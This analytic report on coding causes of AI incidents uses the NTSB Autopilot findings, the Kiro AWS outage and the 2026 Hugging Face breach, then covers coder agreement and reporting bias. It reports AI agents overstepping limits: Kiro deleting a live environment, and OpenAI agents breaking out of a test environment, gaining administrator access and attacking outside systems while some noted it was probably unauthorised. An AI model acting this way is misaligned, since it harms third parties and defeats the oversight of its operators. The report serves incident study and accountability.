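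Hsieh and colleagues also argue that the most frequent cause isn't necessarily the one to fix first. They ranked causes by the severity of the errors and by how much time and money it would take to reduce them.

HFACS starts from a human act, so it fits poorly when an AI agent does the damage on its own. STAMP, a model developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, suits agents better. It treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators, managers, operators and automated controllers each keep part of a system within safe limits, and each relies on feedback from the part it controls. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, which can be the case even if no component breaks.

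An investigator who uses Leveson's approach asks what each controller was responsible for, what it could do, what information it had, and why its actions made sense at the time. After the bakery's midnight payment, the investigator would start with the clerk and then ask the same questions about the owner, who gave the clerk that job, and the vendor, who supplied the screen.

In both models, organisational decisions sit above the operator's act, which is another reason to record the deployer's decisions separately.

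### The Autopilot findings

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, has named both a person and a design in the same finding. It states a "probable cause", which can have several parts, and then lists contributing factors. Four of its investigations concerned Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

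| Crash | The driver | The design | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | Did not react to a crossing truck, because of overreliance | Let the driver disengage for long periods, against Tesla's own guidance | The truck driver failed to give way |
| Culver City, California, 2018 | Did not react to a stationary fire truck, because of inattention and overreliance | Let the driver disengage | None |
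| Mountain View, California, 2018 | Did not react, probably because of a phone game and overreliance | Steered the car out of its lane and monitored the driver's attention poorly | State agencies left a crash barrier damaged, which made the injuries worse |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | Did not react to a crossing truck, because of overreliance | Let the driver disengage, and worked on roads it wasn't designed for | The truck driver failed to give way; the federal road safety regulator had no way to verify safeguards |

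The NTSB found that the car's design was a contributing factor in the Williston crash and part of the probable cause, alongside the driver's inattention, in the Culver City crash. It did not excuse the drivers' inattention, but it investigated the cars too. In this report's terms, the Mountain View crash would have a system failure (the steering), overreliance by the user, and an interaction failure (the weak monitoring), with the unrepaired barrier as a factor in the severity.

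Most people who classify AI incidents lack the NTSB's advantages. The NTSB can compel evidence, and it took almost two years to publish its findings on Mountain View. US law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so naming a cause doesn't directly assign liability. A coder working from three news articles can still use the NTSB's format, as long as the record shows which parts are uncertain.

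### The Kiro outage, from report to record

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

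The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

Amazon replied that the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It had affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which serve customers. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything.

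The test for system failure starts with what Kiro was supposed to do, and the public doesn't know what task the engineer gave it. If the task was a small repair, deleting a live environment was a system failure, because an ordinary customer would expect the agent not to do that. If the task was to rebuild the environment, Kiro may have done its job. Amazon's argument about other tools doesn't settle this, because it shows only that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, and the test is whether a competent engineer would have. The prompt and the tool log, which Amazon has, would probably be enough to decide.

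To classify an incident as use error, the investigator needs to identify a specific act or omission. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. So either the engineer approved the deletion, someone had changed the default, or the default did not work as described. Approving a clear request to delete a live system would be a use error, but an engineer shown only "apply changes?" would have had little chance to catch the problem.

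Misuse would require a knowing breach of the rules, and there is no evidence of one. Some accounts describe the agent as bypassing a required two-person sign-off. According to the Financial Times, nobody required the sign-off in this case, which fits better with Amazon's later decision to make peer review mandatory. If that account is right, the lack of a rule was the deployer's decision, not an evasion that could count as misuse.

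The case for an interaction failure is better but incomplete. The engineer may not have known how much access the agent had, and nobody could quickly undo the result. Amazon later added peer review to the handover, which might well have stopped the deletion if the reviewer could see the plan.

It is less clear whether other engineers would have done the same. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times about a second outage in which engineers let an agent work without intervention, and called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", though The Decoder also reports Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it. The survey came from a company that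 sells code-checking software, and its questions did not cover live systems.

The deployer's part is the best established cause, because Amazon acknowledges it. The company traces the problem to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that was too broad. The evidence that pressure to use the tool contributed is weaker. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use, but no public evidence links that goal to this engineer's choice.

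The resulting record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Mid-December 2025: AWS Cost Explorer unavailable in one region of mainland China, reportedly for 13 hours, after an engineer let Kiro make changes |
| Harm | Loss of one service; Amazon says no customers inquired about it |
| Deployer's decisions | Established: permissions were too broad. Reported: no second approval required |
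| Interaction failure | Probable: the handover lacked a check that Amazon later added. Not known: what the engineer saw, and whether peers would have acted differently |
| System failure | Undetermined: Amazon has the prompt and the tool log |
| Use error | Undetermined: depends on whether the engineer approved the deletion or changed the default |
| Misuse | No evidence |
| Main cause | The deployer's access settings, as the best-supported cause without which the event would probably not have happened |
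| Attribution by others | Amazon: user error, not AI. Financial Times' sources: an agent acting without oversight |

In the last row, the coder records Amazon's label without adopting it. If the logs become public, a coder can update the undetermined rows without changing the others.

### Who "the user" is

Amazon's phrase "user error" could refer to the actions of several people. The engineer gave Kiro the task. An administrator, or possibly the engineer, set up the role with too much access. Managers decided that an agent should have the same permissions as the person running it and that nobody else had to approve its changes. Only giving Kiro the task is clearly a user's action.

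*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) separates three layers that people often treat as one. The developer sets the agent's instructions and default behavior, the deployer supplies credentials and limits, and the user makes the immediate request. In the Kiro case, Amazon filled the first two roles and employed the person in the third. "User error, not AI" therefore attributes the incident to Amazon's staff rather than its product, without distinguishing one engineer's mistake from a decision by the company.

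A workable rule defines the roles by what people did, not by their job titles. The user is whoever gives the agent a particular task, and the deployer is whoever sets its permissions, approval steps or monitoring, even if one person does both. A freelance programmer who gives an agent full access to a client's database and then asks it to tidy a table would have two entries, one as user and one as deployer, because the fix for a careless request differs from the fix for excessive access.

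The rule has a drawback. AWS told The Decoder that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". At a small customer without an IT department, this requirement makes the user a deployer too, with responsibilities they may not understand. In such cases, the coder should ask whether the product made the safer setting obvious. The same question applies to the broad access token in the PocketOS case.

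### The moral crumple zone

The engineer in a case like this can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Her paper "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology and its makers rather than the operator.

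One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB gave the safety operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator bore some of the blame, since someone watching the road could probably have braked in time. But Uber had put one person in a car that rarely needed help and had done little about the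 inattention that predictably follows.

Elish's argument is about how people distribute blame, so it can't show by itself that the operator didn't cause an accident. A bakery clerk who confirms an extra zero after a clear warning has made a use error, even if that label benefits the vendor. The test for interaction failure helps separate such errors from misplaced blame because it establishes how much control the person had.

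### The Hugging Face breach: rogue AI or human failure

In the Kiro case, the company blamed a person and its critics pointed to the agent. These positions were reversed in the argument over the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to a hacking test. OpenAI (2026) first described the event mostly in terms of the models' actions, calling them "hyperfocused" on solving the test, though it also said that it had left its usual safeguards off. News organisations used stronger language, as in the Associated Press's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026).

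Some experts rejected that word immediately. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. By September, a report had given the breach the opposite label, human error, according to Bolt (2026), in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*.

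OpenAI's own fuller account supports neither label alone. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named misaligned behavior by the models, missing safeguards, and weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings. It gives evidence for each:

| Cause | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| The agents' behavior | They attacked outside services that their tasks did not cover. Some wrote that this was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part |
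| The test itself | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other |
| Missing safeguards | OpenAI did not apply its production protections or its monitoring of the models' reasoning to these tests |
| Weak escalation | A team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an alert on 5 July did not know what it meant |

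Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, use the timeline to argue that the failure was human. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI made partial fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. It did not find and stop the last active copy of a model until 29 July, 64 days after the first warning. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called one of the detection gaps "nothing short of negligence".

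These decisions belong in the record. Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. That is a sensible starting point for an investigator deciding whom to hold responsible, but it is too broad for classifying causes. Every software bug also results from something people did, so on this view no incident would be a system failure, and investigators could not use the record to distinguish a model that attacks third parties from one that stays within its task.

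When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, after improving its monitors while investigating this incident. Even so, both results suggest that the same agents would have done far less damage if the deployer had made different decisions.

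A coder should therefore record a system failure and the deployer's decisions as joint main causes, as the NTSB did for Culver City. Without the agents' behavior there would have been no attack, and with the usual safeguards there would probably have been none either. Since both causes were probably necessary, asking what would have happened without each one can't show which mattered more. The coder could also record an interaction failure, because staff could not easily see what the agents were writing to each other. The case for this third entry is weaker, though, since staff had received alerts and could have stopped the test.

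The scope of an investigation can also affect which causes it finds. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover most of what the agents did to Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June. A coder who relied on the outside report alone would have good evidence about the agents and much less about the people who let the tests continue. The record should note the period each source covers.

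### What the FTC chairman said about agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, argued for holding people responsible at an event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Bolt (2026) quotes the remarks at length in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. Ferguson promised to resist talk of agents that "break loose" or have desires of their own. In many of the cases where companies had announced such an escape, Ferguson said, the audit trails showed that the agents had followed someone's instructions. Ferguson said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences.

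This is hard to fault as a principle about responsibility, and it fits the evidence on permissions and safeguards. But it describes the causes of some incidents badly, because a company can be responsible for an agent's action that nobody asked for. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", and the agents' task was to attack a test target, not another company. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access its token gave it.

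The hammer comparison also leaves open who counts as the tool's user. In the Kiro case, it could be the engineer who gave the agent its task, which would put that engineer in Elish's crumple zone, or the company that set the permissions. In a 2024 dissent that suggests some caution about blaming toolmakers, Ferguson argued that the provider of an AI writing service was not liable merely because customers could use it to deceive people. Brinsa reads the dissent and the hammer comparison together as a focus on direction, knowledge, control and conduct, and stresses that the Austin remarks are not law.

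The law may not follow the principle everywhere. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor. Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators but warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to such cases, because the main federal statute requires a person to have gained access intentionally. A company could therefore be responsible for an agent's break-in under consumer protection law even if nobody had committed the crime of hacking. Whoever classifies the incident needn't resolve this but should record who gave the instruction, who granted the access and who could have stopped the agent, since the legal answer may differ for each.

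## Checking that coders agree

The record of the Kiro outage includes judgments, such as rating interaction failure "probable", that another coder might not have made. If coders who read the same reports often choose different labels, a database's totals depend partly on who did the coding. Researchers test for this by having two people code the same incidents separately and measuring how often they agree.

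### From codebook to final labels

A codebook contains the rules that coders follow. For each class, it should give a definition, the evidence a coder needs, some examples, and a way to tell the class from its closest neighbours. The usual procedure is:

1. Draft the codebook.
2. Have two people code a sample of incidents without seeing each other's labels.
3. Measure their agreement, both overall and for each class.
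4. Discuss each disagreement to find out whether it came from a vague rule, a missing fact or a coder's slip.
5. Revise the codebook and repeat with new incidents until agreement is good enough.
6. Code the remaining incidents.

The incidents in step 5 should be new because coders remember what they decided about the old ones. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used 40% of its incidents to develop the categories, 20% to validate them and the last 40% to test agreement.

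Coders also have to agree on what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one incident or one for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. The simplest approach is to fix the list of incidents before anyone starts coding causes.

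### Cohen's kappa on 100 incidents

Suppose two coders sort the same 100 incidents into three classes. The rows show coder A's labels and the columns show coder B's.

| | B: system failure | B: use error | B: interaction failure | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: system failure** | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| **A: use error** | 3 | 16 | 6 | 25 |
| **A: interaction failure** | 7 | 5 | 13 | 25 |
| **Total for B** | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

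The two coders agree on 40 + 16 + 13 = 69 incidents, or 69%. But they would sometimes agree even if they assigned labels at random. Both use "system failure" half the time, so they would both choose it by chance for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of incidents. For each of the other two classes, the figure is 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 37.5%.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

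κ = (0.69 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.315 ÷ 0.625 ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These names are only conventions, and the estimate is uncertain. With 100 incidents, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.36 to 0.65.

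Most of the disagreement involves interaction failure. Of the 31 incidents on which the coders disagreed, one of them chose "interaction failure" for 24 (77%). Where neither coder chose that label, they agreed on 56 of 63 incidents (89%). Kappa, calculated for each class against the other two combined, is also lowest for interaction failure, at 0.36, compared with 0.52 for use error and 0.60 for system failure.

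The coders should reread those 24 incidents before they change the codebook. In 13 of them, the choice was between system failure and interaction failure. A rule to record a system failure whenever the system exceeded a clear limit could help with these. In the other 11, the choice was between use error and interaction failure. For these, the codebook could require the coder to name what the person could not know, see, stop or undo, and to quote the evidence. If the reports don't describe the screen or the controls, the coder should choose "cause not established".

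Some of the 24 disagreements may not be real, because an incident can belong to both classes. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class solves this. If the changes resolved half of the 24 and the totals stayed about the same, agreement would rise to 81% and kappa to about 0.70.

Kappa can also be low when nearly all incidents belong to one class. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 incidents as system failures and ten as use errors. Chance agreement is then 82%, so even if they agree on 90 incidents, kappa is only 0.44. Researchers should publish the full table of both coders' labels so that readers can see why kappa is high or low.

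### Published figures for AI incidents

In the Carnegie Mellon study of AI agents, Wang and colleagues first tested whether two coders agreed on which of 50 candidate incidents to include, and kappa was 0.85. After more than sixteen rounds of revising the codebook, the same two coders separately coded 139 incidents. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioral drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy.

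These are good results, but new coders would probably agree less, because these two had developed the categories together. Some figures also depend on very few cases. "No effective repair" applies to 42 of the 695 incidents, so a typical sample of 139 would include only about eight. The two coders then divided the other 556 incidents between them, so most incidents had only one coder.

Coders can reliably apply a label that covers two different problems, so a high kappa does not show that a category is well designed. Kappa was 0.89 for boundary violation, the mode that mixes likely interaction failures with likely system failures.

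Studies of faults inside AI services report even higher agreement. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), kappa was 0.89 for four types of root cause, but the test covered only 31 incidents and the confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* reports 0.93 for root causes. Its researchers did several rounds of labelling and adopted the best result, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

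*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an outside engineer agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample, a kappa of 1.00. But two coders who agree only 86% of the time in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. Technical faults may also be easier to classify than interaction failures, since engineers can often check them against logs.

Revising a codebook can lower agreement on some categories. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes a tool for coding non-technical errors, such as poor communication, in cases where surgical patients died. After a revision, kappa rose for five of six measures, including from 0.82 to 0.92 for leadership, but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for situational awareness. The overall figure hid this drop because it rose from 0.64 to 0.69.

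David Lyell's team, which analysed the 266 medical device reports, settled its labels by consensus. This corrects slips and gives each report one agreed label, but it doesn't show how often the coders initially disagreed or whether they usually adopted the more senior person's label. Coders should save their original labels before discussing them so that they can report both.

### The dispute over HFACS

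Aviation researchers have tested agreement on human causes for longer, and they still dispute the results. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) studied the US military's version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which adds 147 detailed codes. As part of a safety course, 123 naval aviators used it to code one of two real accidents.

The aviators mostly agreed on which codes did not apply. In the fixed-wing accident, agreement was acceptable for 72% of the codes that most of them rejected. But only seven codes were chosen by at least half of the aviators, and agreement was not acceptable for any of them. The helicopter accident showed the same pattern. O'Connor's threshold was strict, since about 89% of the aviators had to give the same answer for agreement on a code to count as acceptable. Even so, a code that half of trained investigators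 select and half reject is of little use for counting causes.

A long list of codes can produce high overall agreement because most codes obviously do not apply to a given incident. For example, any two coders would agree that a bakery's wrong payment did not involve altitude sickness. Reports of agreement on a long list should give separate figures for the codes that coders selected.

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that only six of the papers had specifically tested agreement between coders, and that five of those six had found the system unreliable. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military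 version of the system was unreliable.

In a reply published with Burnham's letter, Shappell, one of the system's creators, argued that the military had added the detailed codes to the original system, which has 19 categories. Some evidence supports this defence. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals to sort 95 causes into those categories after a two-day course, and found the system reliable. When the participants repeated the task two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier answers slightly more than they had agreed with each other.

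However, the participants received causes that someone had already extracted from accident reports. Coders of AI incidents usually have to find the causes in a news story first, and they can disagree about that too. Five of the 19 categories also fell below the minimum for reliability, including skill-based errors and decision errors, which roughly correspond to slips and mistakes. That is another reason to make the type of error an optional detail.

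Coders working from direct observation agree reasonably well. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts apply the system to observations from heart surgery at two hospital systems, and found kappas of 0.635 and 0.642. A new AI incident scheme with a few broad classes could reasonably aim for similar agreement at first.

### Language models as coders

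Language models can code thousands of incidents faster than people can read them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses them to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Some ratings differed by much more, partly because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

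MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test on ten incidents. Two experts coded the incidents separately, then agreed on labels, which the researchers compared with the answers of eight models. For ordered ratings they used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

The experts agreed only weakly on some questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU question. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on all five classification schemes.

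This result is weaker than it sounds. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning about these ten incidents. The researchers then tested the clarifications on the same ten, so the model may do worse on new ones. They plan to set aside other incidents to check this. The comparison also favours the models, because it compares their agreement with the consensus to the two experts' agreement with each other. Each expert helped to write the consensus, so they would probably match it more often than they matched their colleague.

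Every model exceeded the experts' level of agreement on MIT's causal taxonomy, the scheme closest to this report's subject. But the researchers did not correct these agreement scores for chance, and a model that always answered "after deployment" would nearly always be right on timing, one of the taxonomy's three fields.

According to MIT's dashboard, its model agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That standard is low for some fields, especially severity.

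In a separate test, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, with three or four human coders. The coders decided whether each incident involved a particular subject, such as a certain group of people, and a particular kind of harm. A full match required both. The table gives the average kappa.

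| Topic | Decision | Between humans | Between model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries from self-driving vehicles | Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| | Kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| AI chatbots | Subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| | Kind of harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Counting only full matches, the model agreed with human coders more often than they agreed with each other. But it was much worse than they were at recognising the relevant harm in the vehicle cases, and the overall score would not have shown this. Mengesha and colleagues warn that one perfect score on the chatbot topic may be due to a coder having seen the model's labels.

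In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), researchers used a model to identify which work tasks an incident involved. The kappa between the model's answers and the researchers' consensus was 0.76, which is substantial agreement on most scales but below the level they had set in advance.

None of these tests measured how well a model distinguishes system failures, use errors and interaction failures. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, but anyone using one for this should have people code a sample first, then test the model on incidents that weren't used to write its instructions. Running the model several times also helps to check whether its answers are consistent. In MIT's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy,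 since a model can repeat the same mistake.

Disagreement between models can help identify which incidents people should check. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to independently sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of security risk or mark them as out of scope. It classed incidents as ambiguous when the models could not agree. An organisation with few human coders could send them those incidents first, along with a random sample of the rest, because all three models can make the same error.

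### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two coders can agree on a label and both be wrong. In *Evaluation Blindness*, two of the 20 incidents involved legal advice or citations that an AI model had made up. Both coders labelled these by their consequence, legal liability, rather than by their mechanism, the model's fabrication. This raised kappa, but the labels would mislead anyone using them to find out what went wrong.

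Coders also usually read the same sparse report. Two coders who knew only Amazon's statement about Kiro would probably both record a use error, without knowing what the engineer had seen before the deletion. A third coder with the same statement would increase the agreement but provide no new evidence.

Paeth and colleagues, who draw on years of editing the AI Incident Database, argue that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Companies may have lost the relevant logs or never kept them, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. Deciding whether a system caused a harm also requires judging what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. They found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between coders but did not remove it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experience. They recommend recording uncertainty, for instance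 by marking a label as "known" or "potential", so that editors can upgrade or downgrade it later.

The best check on accuracy is to compare some of the labels with a fuller investigation. O'Connor did something similar by comparing aviators' codes with the causes that two human factors experts agreed on for each accident. For the fixed-wing accident, the experts chose 21 codes, and the aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only six. Experts can be wrong too, but comparing the aviators only with each other would not have revealed such a large gap. For AI incidents, a coder could label a case from early news reports and compare the result with a later investigation based on logs.

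### Hindsight and outcome bias

Coders nearly always know how an incident ended, and this affects their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes coders judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person making it knew at the time.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and some were told how it had supposedly ended. These participants rated the ending they were given as more likely, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

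Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested outcome bias in 1988. In one of their cases, a physician decided to go ahead with a risky heart operation. Participants rated the decision better when the patient lived than when the patient died, even though the physician had the same information in both versions.

Professional reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthesiologists accounts of real cases in which patients had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by about 30 percentage points.

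An AI incident could produce the same effect. Suppose the bakery's clerk approves a mistyped payment of $9,000. A coder may see an ordinary slip if the supplier returns the money the next morning, but if the bakery goes bankrupt, the coder may see recklessness and start looking for a broken rule that would make the approval misuse. Two coders who both know about the bankruptcy could make the same mistake and still have a perfect kappa.

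The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the coder at first. One person prepares a file that contains the request, the logs, the screen and the rules, but leaves out how much harm followed. The coder chooses a label and saves it, then reads the rest of the material. They can change the label if the new material contains evidence about the cause, but they have to give a reason and keep the original label on record.

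The file has to include some of what happened, because a use error is partly defined by an unexpected result. The coder needs to know that the assistant paid the wrong amount, but not that the bakery closed. Removing the company's own verdict and headlines about "rogue" AI also helps. Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong severity ratings, so the tracker's severity step receives only a structured list of harms.

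Coders will still guess that a file from an incident database ended badly. An organisation with its own logs can mix in uneventful cases, such as nights when the clerk approved a payment list that showed no amounts and every invoice was correct. If coders find fault with the clerk only on the night of the misprint, they are judging the clerk by the result.

To measure the bias, a researcher can repeat Caplan's experiment with AI incidents, giving half the coders a version with minor harm and the other half one with serious harm. If coders choose "use error" or "misuse" clearly more often for the serious version, the codebook needs stricter rules on evidence. The experiment takes more coders than most databases have, but a test on a few typical cases would show whether the problem is large enough to matter.

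## Correcting for who reports and whom they blame

Coders can count only the incidents that are reported to them. If people are more likely to report system failures than interaction failures, the database will contain too large a share of system failures, even if coders agree on every label. The best evidence on this difference in reporting comes from medical devices, where auditors have compared the incidents that happened in hospitals with those reported to the regulator.

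### How reports get lost

In the mid-1980s the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, followed reports from one organisation to the next. For the GAO's *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), it asked a representative sample of community hospitals about significant problems they had had in 1984 with ten kinds of device, including infusion pumps and heart valves. It then contacted every organisation that a hospital had notified. The GAO's Eleanor Chelimsky gave Congress the results for 1,175 problems in testimony in May 1987:

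| How far the report got | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Any organisation outside the hospital | 51% |
| The manufacturer's central files | 12% |
| FDA's files | Under 1% |

These figures don't describe reporting today, because the GAO chose devices that experts considered troublesome and manufacturers had no general duty to report until December 1984. But more recent estimates are also low. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an Australian estimate that about 0.5% of adverse events with devices reach an official database. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combines surveys of health professionals, in which about 45% had encountered such an event and about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, and someone who has reported one event may have left many others unreported.

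The GAO also found that hospitals were more likely to tell outsiders about problems they blamed on the manufacturer, such as a design flaw, than about problems they blamed on users. Devices under a warranty or service contract had almost twice the reporting rate of other devices. A hospital may get a broken pump repaired by reporting it, but it gains little from reporting a nurse's mistake.

More surprisingly, hospitals were less likely to report a problem if it had injured a patient, and one of the unreported problems involved a death. *Evaluating the impact* instead assumes that people report deaths more often than other events. German authorities received reports of about 17 device-related deaths a year from 2005 to 2015. Dividing that by a reporting rate of 0.5% gives more than 3,000 a year, which the paper describes as probably too high. An analyst therefore needs a separate reporting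 rate for each kind of event, but those rates rarely exist.

### Whom each party blames

Manufacturers, who have a reason to blame the user, filed 241 of the 266 reports in the 2023 analysis of machine-learning devices. Users have a reason to blame the product or say nothing. For *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025) interviewed 31 people from hospitals, device companies and the health ministry in Israel, where a law on medical devices is not yet in force. A company's chief executive said, "Hospitals often avoid reporting when there's a user error". A ministry official complained that, according to manufacturers, "it's always the medical staff's fault". A head nurse admitted to blaming the device, just as companies deny it is at fault.

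These are opinions, mostly about somebody else, but they suggest two biases that affect the count of use errors in opposite directions. Hospitals that don't report their mistakes lower the count, while manufacturers that blame users for design faults raise it by adding incidents that belong in another class. The total could therefore look about right even if many individual labels were wrong.

Interaction failures pose a different problem, which is that often nobody thinks there is anything to report. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys software to help decide which patients to see first. The physicians find it useless and ignore it, but don't report a malfunction because the software is running normally. In another of their examples, a tool gives a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, a scale on which an 80% risk appears as about 1.39. Many clinicians would misread that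 number and could misdiagnose patients for years without anything looking like a device problem.

Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, expected reporting to be particularly low for indirect harms from medical AI. This was a prediction in the plan for a review, so it isn't yet evidence. They also list more general reasons why harms go unreported, such as people not connecting the harm with the device or not knowing how to report it.

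### Late, miscoded, duplicate and publicised reports

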